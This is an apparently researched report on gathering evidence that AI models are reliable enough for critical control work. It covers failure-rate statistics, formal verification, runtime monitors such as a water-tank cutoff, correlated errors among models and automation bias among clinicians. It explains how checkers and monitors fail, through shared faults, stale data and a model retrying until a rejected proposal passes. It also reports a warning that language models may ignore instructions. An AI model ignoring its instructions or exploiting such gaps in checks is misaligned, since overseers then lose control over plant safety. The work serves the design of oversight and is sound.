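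The size of the advantage also depends on the location. Waymo has about the same rate of injury crashes in Phoenix as in San Francisco, but the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore 71% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco. Neither figure is much evidence of how Waymo would compare with human drivers on a snowy rural road.

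Fleets can gather enough evidence to show reliability, but they gather most of it after release. Waymo calls its mileage data retrospective and uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road. The miles also span years of software updates, so they are better evidence about Waymo's development process than about the current version.

Few critical systems could copy this approach. Waymo's results are precise partly because they are based on 183 injury crashes. A grid operator can't wait for dozens of blackouts to learn how often its model causes them.

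### Getting more from less evidence

**Prior evidence.** A Bayesian estimate lets an operator count evidence from before the test. In the simplest version, the operator treats earlier experience as a number of clean trials. If a sister plant's record counts as 20,000 clean trials, another 10,000 at the new site are enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. The 20,000 is hard to justify, since the other plant may have different equipment and a different mix of requests. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme case in which engineers want even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. The engineers would essentially have to believe the system was that reliable before they started testing.

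Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show this dependence with imprecise probability, which uses a set of starting beliefs instead of one and gives a range of answers. Suppose a cautious engineer thinks the earlier evidence is worth 100 trials and an optimist thinks it is worth 20,000. After 1,000 clean trials, their limits are one failure in about 370 and one in 7,000, so the answer still depends mostly on the starting belief. After 100,000 clean trials, the limits are one in 33,000 and one in 40,000, and the disagreement hardly matters.

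The method also divides a model's work into areas such as law and programming, and those into narrower ones such as programming in Python. Results in one narrow area inform the estimates for neighbouring areas, and the operational profile determines how much each area counts. But the method assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks, which suits a chatbot that answers single questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say agents need a different kind of model.

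Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to large simulated tests. If a model takes a minute to handle an outage request, 1,000 copies can work through three million simulated requests in about two days, and power-flow software can check many of the results. A run with no failures would support a claim of one failure in a million, but only for requests like the simulated ones. Suppose one real request in 1,000 involves something the simulator never produces, and the model fails on a tenth of those requests. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, however long the simulation runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) added that such tests shift the doubt to the testing software and to whatever judges the answers.

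An operator can also run the model in parallel with its staff, giving it live requests but no authority, and compare its answers with their decisions. This tests the model on the real operational profile, including misspelled requests. At CAISO's volume, a year without an error would support an upper limit on the error rate of about one in 85,000. The comparison misses any error that the model and the staff both make, and a single year may not include the worst storm of the decade. It also can't show how the model would handle the consequences of its own actions, because the model takes no actions during the test.

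In a staged release, the operator gives the model authority over a few low-risk decisions and extends it as the record grows. Malik's network agents work roughly this way. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 10,000 decisions without a failure, and with no other information, there is about a 5% chance of a failure in the next 530 decisions and a 50% chance in the next 10,000. Going slowly doesn't make a failure less likely in the end, but the failure affects fewer people, and engineers may find an error at one site before every site has it.

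The table gives rough estimates of what each method could support for an organisation with 700 decisions a day. The estimates all assume clean results and an unchanged model.

| Method | Lowest failure rate it can realistically support | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that experts check by hand | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The labour of checking 3,000 to 30,000 answers |
| Bayesian estimate with prior evidence | A few times lower than the tests alone | How well the earlier evidence fits this model and site |
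| Imprecise probability | About the same, stated as a range | The same, and it covers only separate tasks |
| Simulation | 1 in a million for simulated situations, perhaps 1 in 10,000 for real ones | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| A year in parallel | 1 in 85,000 | Errors the staff don't notice; rare conditions |
| A year of staged release, ending with the equivalent of 100 full site-years | 1 in 8 million | Errors nobody notices; conditions that affect every site at once |

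The hundred site-years in the last row equal 876,000 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. To demonstrate SIL 3, a hundred sites would have to run for at least 34 years without changing the model. An operator who needs that level sooner has to put other protection around the model or find a different kind of evidence.

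## Can formal proof or an independent checker make an unreliable model safe to use?

An independent checker can make an unreliable model safe to use if engineers can state the danger as a limit on something measurable, such as the level in a tank or the power flowing through a line. The checker blocks any command that would cross the limit, so the model's error rate matters much less. Medical advice and disputed benefit claims have no comparable check, because nobody can write a formula for the right answer.

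Engineers can try to verify the model, each of its outputs, or the whole system around it. A proof about the model would cover every answer it could give. A check on an output covers only that output and does not make the model more reliable. A proof about the system shows that the controlled equipment stays within its limits whatever the model does.

### Proofs about the model

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tested. For a neural network, the usual method is to calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2x − y, where x is between 1 and 1.1 and y is between 0.9 and 1. Its output must then be between 1 and 1.3. The verifier uses that range to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network. If the final range is within the safe limits,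 the property holds for every input in the original range. If the final range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller ranges and checks each one.

Researchers compare such verifiers in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. One group of problems used small networks that predicted how to run a power grid's generators. The verifiers checked whether a change in load could push voltages, line flows or generator output too far past their limits. These networks had between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, so a utility could realistically hope for a proof about a small predictive model.

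The biggest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while many open language models have tens of billions. One group of problems used vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models. The researchers who proposed that group shrank its networks to at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to state the property to be proved. For an image classifier, that property can be that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by less than a set amount. Text has no obvious equivalent, because adding the word "not" should often reverse the answer. To prove that a model "gives correct advice", engineers would have to define the correct replies to every possible request, including requests with missing or contradictory facts.

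Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of how likely a model is to give an acceptable reply to one particular prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that answers this question for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The verifier explores the possible replies, starting with the most probable, and a conventional program tests each finished reply. If replies with a combined probability of 90% have passed, 2% have failed and 8% remain unexplored, the chance of an acceptable reply is certain to be between 90% and 98%.

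That result holds for one exact wording, so an operator who rephrases the request needs a new calculation. A program must also be able to test the property. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantee is only as good as the chosen test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives only a lower bound on the chance of harmful output, so it can expose a dangerous prompt but can't show that a prompt is safe.

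### Checking control code before it runs

An output is easier to check when it is a program, because engineers can check it before it controls anything. They have two main methods. A model checker explores every state a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, such as "the pump never runs while the tank is full". (The "model" here is a mathematical description of the program, not an AI model.) A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step of a written proof that the program follows its rules.

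Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, run to about 165,000 lines. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives this example to explain why he spent a decade mainly on software testing instead. He now thinks AI may make proof practical for large systems, and regards the best models of late 2025 as a major advance. AI-written proofs are attractive because nobody has to trust the model. As long as the proof assistant works, it rejects any false proof, so a hallucination only wastes time.

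*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models could write a program together with a proof that it met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 82% in Dafny, where software finds much of the proof automatically. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tested an easier task, restoring missing proof hints in finished Dafny programs. The best single model succeeded about 89% of the time, and at least one of the models succeeded on about 96% of the programs.

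Longer programs are harder for models to verify. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) cites a benchmark where models verified more than 58% of single functions but only 3.69% of programs made of several functions. Current models probably do better now, since Bursuc and colleagues ran their test before the improvement that Donaldson describes.

The checker rejects any program without a valid proof, so a 27% success rate doesn't mean that the other 73% of programs are dangerous. When it rejects one, an engineer either asks the model again or writes the code by hand. The success rate therefore measures how much work the model saves.

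For programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the early system LLM4PLC sent errors from a compiler and a model checker back to the language model to fix. This raised the pass rate from 47% to 72%, according to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 301 PLC tasks, using four code-generation methods. They ran each program alongside a reference program and compared the outputs after every scan (one pass through the control loop). Of 9,632 attempts, 84% compiled but only 72% matched the reference outputs. When the models wrote code without extra help, they succeeded on 87% of the shortest tasks and 49% of those whose reference program was longer than 80 lines.

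Some of the errors were brief. One program was supposed to shift a row of four bits by one place, but it copied the new bit into all four places at once. Its outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset cleared them, and were correct at the end of the run. On a real machine, two wrong scans could be enough to open a valve. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs with faulty behaviour and found that checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them.

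Chen and colleagues tested the programs on chosen inputs, whereas a model checker would cover every possible sequence of inputs. *SemaPLC* (2026) notes that engineers have already applied model checking to industrial-sized PLC software. But a model checker checks only the rules it is given. The faulty program would satisfy a rule that all four bits must be off after a reset.

A program can also follow safety rules without being useful. For example, it could avoid overfilling a tank by never starting the pump. The benchmark in *PLCWorld* (2026) therefore runs generated code in a simulated plant and scores task success and safety violations separately.

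### The specification problem

Engineers might prove that the inlet to a tank is always closed when the level reading is above 4.85 metres. If the level sensor breaks and reads zero, the tank will still overflow, as in the earlier example of generated code, even though the program has followed its rule. A better set of rules would also close the inlet if water has been flowing in for several minutes and the reading hasn't changed, but somebody has to think of that failure before they can write a rule for it.

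Donaldson points out that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification. The risk is greater if the language model writes the specification as well as the code. *Grading the Graders* (2026) found that even in the most rigorous scheme it surveyed, Lean checked proofs of statements that the model itself had written. If a model misreads a pressure limit of 8 bar as 80, it can produce a wrong rule, a program that follows the rule and a valid proof that the program does so. A benefits agency could prove that its software follows a formal version of the statute, but a lawyer would still have to check that the formal version means the same as the statute.

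This problem is manageable for many physical hazards. The height of a tank and the rating of a power line are already on record, and a list of such limits is much shorter than the control program, so engineers can review it line by line. They can also test the list by checking that it rejects programs with known faults. It would make sense for engineers to write the safety rules themselves and let the model write the code and the proof.

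Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the neural-network contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Most of these errors came from one unfinished tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Donaldson describes a testing campaign that found 50 bugs in an established program analyser, but he isn't fully convinced that such bugs are very dangerous in practice. His doubt is reasonable, because a bug in the checker does harm only if it hides a fault in the program.

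### Agents that call a power-flow solver

Grid engineers use conventional software to calculate the voltages and power flows in a network. A typical solver starts with a guess, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the physical equations, and corrects it until the error is negligible. A language model could write out the voltages directly, but nothing would guarantee that they satisfied the equations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that leaves the calculation to such a solver. *PFAgent* (2026), written partly by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, adds that engineers should be able to check an agent's numerical claims against the code it ran.

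*Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (Etingov and Biswas, 2026) describes another PNNL design. An engineer types a request, and a coordinating agent divides it into smaller tasks for specialised agents. Each of these follows a "skill", a file that sets out the procedure, the required inputs and the checks to make. The agents can use the simulator, a commercial program called PSS®E, only through 21 approved functions, such as loading a grid model or running a simulation. PSS®E does the calculations, and the agents collect and plot the results.

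In one test, the engineer asked for a ten-second simulation of a Texas test grid with a 0.3-second short circuit. The agent set up the study, ran it and extracted the voltages and frequencies. Versions based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both completed the tasks they were tested on. But Etingov and Biswas didn't systematically repeat the runs, so their study gives no error rate. The tasks were also planning studies, which engineers can review before anyone acts on them.

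The solver prevents the model's arithmetic errors by doing the calculations itself. It doesn't stop an agent from loading last year's grid or simulating a fault on the wrong line, in which case the result would be accurate for the wrong grid or fault. The skills include an instruction to report missing data instead of inventing it, but an instruction is weak protection. PNNL's Alex Anderson warned at the 2026 panel in Montreal that language models may ignore instructions, according to Khuhro's account.

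Anderson's own design has a stronger safeguard. After recommending an action, the agent runs a contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid would survive the loss of another piece of equipment. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 40 megawatts and have a limit of 100. If the agent proposes taking one out for maintenance, the other two will carry 60 each. The analysis then simulates losing a second line. The last one would have to carry all 120, so the plan fails.

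For this check to be independent, separate software should run the analysis on every proposal, so the agent can't skip it or misreport the result. Even then, the dangerous plan will pass if the database wrongly gives the last line a limit of 130 megawatts.

### Runtime assurance, with a water tank

Runtime assurance protects a plant while the model is running. It works in four steps:

1. The complex component, here a language model, proposes a command.
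2. A monitor, which is a small conventional program, reads the sensors and calculates where the command could take the plant.
3. The monitor compares the result with the safe limits and allows for the time a takeover would need.
4. If there is enough margin, the command goes ahead. If not, a simple controller takes over until the plant is well within its limits again.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring because engineers can't inspect a language model's reasoning but can check its outputs.

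The time needed for the switch determines how early it must happen. Suppose a small water tank overflows at 5 metres, and a fully open inlet raises the level by 1 centimetre a second when nobody is using water. The monitor reads the level every 2 seconds, so its latest reading can be 2 seconds old, and it takes another second to order the switch. The inlet valve then needs 20 seconds to close. Because the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the tank takes in as much water as in 10 seconds of full flow. The total delay is therefore equivalent to 13 seconds of full flow. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 centimetres, then

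switching level = overflow level − (rate of rise × delay) − sensor error = 500 − (1 × 13) − 2 = 485 cm

The simple controller must take over at 4.85 metres. If engineers forgot the delay and the sensor error and set the switch at 4.95 metres, the water could reach 5.10 metres and overflow.

The model's response time doesn't appear in this calculation because the monitor acts without waiting for the model. If the plant instead relied on a new command from the model, and the model took 30 seconds to produce it, the plant would have to send the request at 4.55 metres, and the command would have to be correct.

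With the monitor in place, the tank won't overflow even if the model always sends a command to open the inlet fully. That guarantee depends on the sensor, the monitor and the valve, all of which engineers know how to test and rate. So the model could act autonomously here even if nobody knew its error rate. It could still run the pumps at the most expensive time of day, which would waste money but wouldn't be dangerous.

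After closing the inlet valve, the simple controller also has to reopen it at some lower level. Otherwise, if customers draw enough water to lower the level by half a centimetre a second, the tank will be empty about 16 minutes after the valve closes. The controller therefore has to be able to run the tank by itself, perhaps for days.

Complicated systems, such as a grid where each change affects power flows hundreds of kilometres away, are harder to analyse than a tank with one inlet. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the equipment stable. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the last target. They conclude that most of these designs lack a formal proof of stability, which they consider the field's central open problem.

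### How much risk gets past the checker?

As with the waterworks' chlorine cutoff, the chance of harm is the chance that a proposal is dangerous multiplied by the chance that the checker misses it. Suppose 1% of a model's proposals are dangerous and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. The chance of harm is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 proposals. A system that makes 500 proposals a day would take a harmful action about once every 200 days, which may still be far too often.

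Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose some of the dangerous proposals come from a fault that the model and the checker share, such as an outdated line rating in a common database. The checker misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest.

| Dangerous proposals with a shared cause | Chance of harm per proposal | At 500 proposals a day |
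|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | Every 200 days |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | Every 100 days |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | Every 18 days |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | Every 4 days |
| 10% | 1 in 990 | Every 2 days |

If the model and the checker fail for the same reason on one dangerous proposal in 20, harm is about 50 times as frequent as it would be if their failures were independent. Improving the checker would hardly help, because harm would still occur at a rate of one in 2,000 even if it caught every other dangerous proposal. Giving the checker its own sensors and data would help more.

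A checker also gives less protection when the model can try repeatedly. Systems such as LLM4PLC return a rejected output to the model with the error message, and the model tries again. Suppose the model has misunderstood a request and everything it proposes is dangerous. If each proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the checker, the chance that at least one passes in 100 attempts is about 10%. It could be much higher if the checker lacks a rule, since the model may eventually propose something that rule would have caught. An operator can limit this risk by sending a request to an engineer after a few rejections.

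A checker can also reject safe proposals. Suppose it rejects 2% of them. Of the 500 proposals a day, 5 are dangerous and 495 are safe, so it correctly rejects about 5 and wrongly rejects about 10. Stricter limits would catch more of the dangerous proposals but cause more false alarms. In the water tank, a false alarm does almost no harm, because the simple controller takes over for a while. For a grid operator, it could postpone urgent maintenance, and in a hospital it could delay a patient's treatment.

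### Several layers of guarantees

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single checker can make an agent safe, because the information it would need becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before it sets out, one layer checks that the plan follows the instructions and doesn't disturb anyone during rest hours. A second layer checks conditions using sensor data and removes from the plan a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot is moving, a third layer stops it when a resident steps into the corridor, which the first layer couldn't have done because the resident wasn't there yet.

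Each layer comes with a probability that it does its job. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

chance that all three layers work ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each work 99% of the time, all three work at once at least 97% of the time. The worst case is exactly 97%, and it occurs when no two layers ever fail at the same time, so their failures add up to 3%.

The failure rates add up here because each layer guards against a different danger, so one failure is enough to cause harm. In the earlier calculation, the checker was a backup for the model, so harm required both to fail. A shared cause of failure, which made harm more likely in that case, makes it less likely here. If all three layers always failed on the same occasions, the overall failure rate would be only 1%.

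Bensalem and colleagues are convincing about timing, but their case for the probabilities is weaker. To keep the total below one failure in 100,000, each layer could fail no more than about once in 300,000 uses. By the rule of three, showing that a layer meets this limit would take around 900,000 independent trials without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps aren't independent, that nobody has a complete method for estimating the probabilities, and that the estimates have to be redone when the model changes.

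Some hazards don't need all three layers. The tank's monitor prevents an overflow without checking why the model tried to add more water. The other layers are needed when the danger depends on what someone asked for or is allowed to do.

### Bad data, missing defaults and tasks that are hard to check

A checker with wrong data can approve a dangerous command, however good its logic. Anderson warned the Montreal panel that stale data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures on the grid. Conventional plants already face this problem, and their remedies work here too. A tank can have a float switch that works differently from its main level sensor, and a monitor can reject any reading that is too old. In a grid, physical laws link the measurements, so software can often spot one that doesn't fit the others. These measures make bad data less likely to cause harm, but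 a proof about the checker's logic won't show by how much.

Runtime assurance also needs something safe to switch to, and some decisions have no safe default. Refusing a maintenance request is usually safe for a week, but not if the line is about to fail. In an emergency department, someone has to wait no matter who is treated first, so a monitor can't protect patients by stopping the queue. The usual fallback is the existing procedure, in which a nurse decides who goes first. This is reasonable, but the nurse can also make mistakes and needs time to take over, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee the tank has.

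The hardest objection to answer is that many valuable tasks have no easy check. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the document an assistant cites, but not that the assistant found every relevant document. In a benefit claim, it can check dates and add up savings, but not decide whether two people live together as a couple. An operator can divide such a task, let software check the parts it can and leave the rest to people. The model should then only advise on the parts software can't check, even if its record on the other parts is excellent.

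When a program can check the whole task, conventional software can sometimes also do the task, and then a language model adds little. A language model is more useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with proofs and some switching plans.

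## Do second models and human supervisors catch the errors?

A second model or a human supervisor catches many of a model's errors, but far fewer than expected from their individual error rates. Different language models tend to get the same questions wrong, and people tend to accept a plausible wrong answer. This matters most for work that conventional software can't check, such as deciding a disputed benefit claim, where another model or a person is often the only protection.

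### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models each judge whether an outage request is safe to approve, and each is wrong 1% of the time. Software takes the majority answer, so the vote fails when at least two models are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chances are:

- exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- all three wrong: 0.01³ = 0.000001
- total: 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000

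Now suppose a tenth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading sentence in the operating procedure. All three are then wrong together on 0.1% of requests, and each makes its own errors on another 0.9%.

- shared error: 0.001
- two or three separate errors at once: 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00024
- total: 0.00124, or about 12 in 10,000

At 500 requests a day, that is the difference between one wrong decision a week and four. Adding more models would barely help, because 10 of the 12 errors are shared.

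### Programs written independently

Engineers once had similar hopes for conventional software. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each result. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

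Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults appeared at both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, though they didn't reject it because of one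 experiment.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with 115 expected. The main shared mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points. The specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

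Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, so voting mostly protected against choosing that program. The worst group still failed 419 times.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different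 companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

The figure was higher still for Colombian law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

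Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the models' errors is φ, then k models are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

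Larger panels have the same problem. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. On programming tasks, the figure was 7.9%. A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so no vote among these models could have got those problems right.

Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

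These numbers may not apply to outage requests or benefit claims. Some questions that every model gets wrong may have faulty answer keys, which would exaggerate the overlap in the models' errors. But the pattern appears in law, mathematics, programming and forecasting, so an operator shouldn't assume that errors are independent without measuring the overlap.

### What a second model can still do

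A second model is more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. Operators can have two models judge each case and send every disagreement to a person. The errors that get through are those the models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both models accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

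Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge claims from five datasets and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. If two models each err 1% of the time and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong in about 26 of every 10,000 cases, compared with 1 if their errors were independent.

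The second model would thus expose about 74% of the first one's errors. The two would disagree on about 1.5% of cases, so at 500 decisions a day an engineer would have to review about seven. The check catches many errors for little effort, but it makes undetected errors only about four times rarer, rather than a hundred times.

Choosing the second model from a different family reduced shared errors only slightly in a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text. The correlation between models' judgements was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, while shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. These models erred so often that many of their shared errors were coincidences. With accurate models, nearly all shared errors come from the correlation, so choosing a different family should help more. At an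 error rate of 1%, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 37 to 27 per 10,000 claims.

Operators can also ask both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If both models agree that a line is overloaded and also agree that it isn't, they share an error, which operators can detect without knowing the right answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

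The network repair agents that Malik describes also require several "independent model invocations" to agree on critical decisions. Malik doesn't report how often the invocations are wrong together, and repeated runs of a single model would probably share even more errors than different models do.

### The ironies of automation

If the models disagree, somebody has to decide, and many organisations want a person to approve the model's actions anyway. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation makes that job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, who mostly have to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens.

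People are bad at watching for rare failures. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also difficult. Skills fade without practice, yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and running the plant takes more skill than normal. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The first people to supervise an automated plant could still draw on years of running it by hand, experience that later operators lack. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may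 require the most spending on operator training.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies closely to language models. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer's work. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a language model's wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one.

### What people do with wrong advice

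*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice.

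The 76.1% covers both the cases with good advice and those with bad advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group when the advice was good, they were right in only about 62% of the cases where it was bad. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of these physicians may not have read the bad advice.

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect, though it used a simulated AI and no generated text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 27 radiologists in the experiment graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

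| Who | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained physicians | 90.5% | About 62% (estimate) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

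In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than an operator would tolerate in ordinary work, in half of the cases in one and 30% in the other. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because people would have learned to trust the tool. The physicians' trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

Physicians in real clinics may be less prone to copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians wrote much the same notes whether or not they had a chatbot's assessment. But the trial didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians caught.

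Second models may help people notice errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light doesn't warn of errors that all the models share.

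### Losing the skill

Some of the clearest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy in Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers. After clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the mix of patients or something else may also have changed. The AI analysed images, so the result may not apply to people who use a language model to study outage requests.

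A similar loss in a control room would make operators worse at spotting bad recommendations and at working without the model. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage.

### The case for human approval

Whether a person improves on the model depends partly on which is better at the task. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In those experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than AI at the task, but worse than AI alone when the AI was better.

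A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but wrongly overrules a share s of the correct answers. The review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > s × (1 − e)

If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors improves accuracy as long as she spoils fewer than one in eight correct answers. That limit falls to about one in 200 if the model is wrong 1% of the time.

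The *JAMA* essay predicts that AI alone could soon outperform physicians using AI in parts of medicine. One of its four authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI, but independent evidence is consistent with this prediction. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. The physicians evidently made little use of the model's abilities. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest gain, and other work that suggests larger gains when physicians have AI training or a workflow designed for working with AI.

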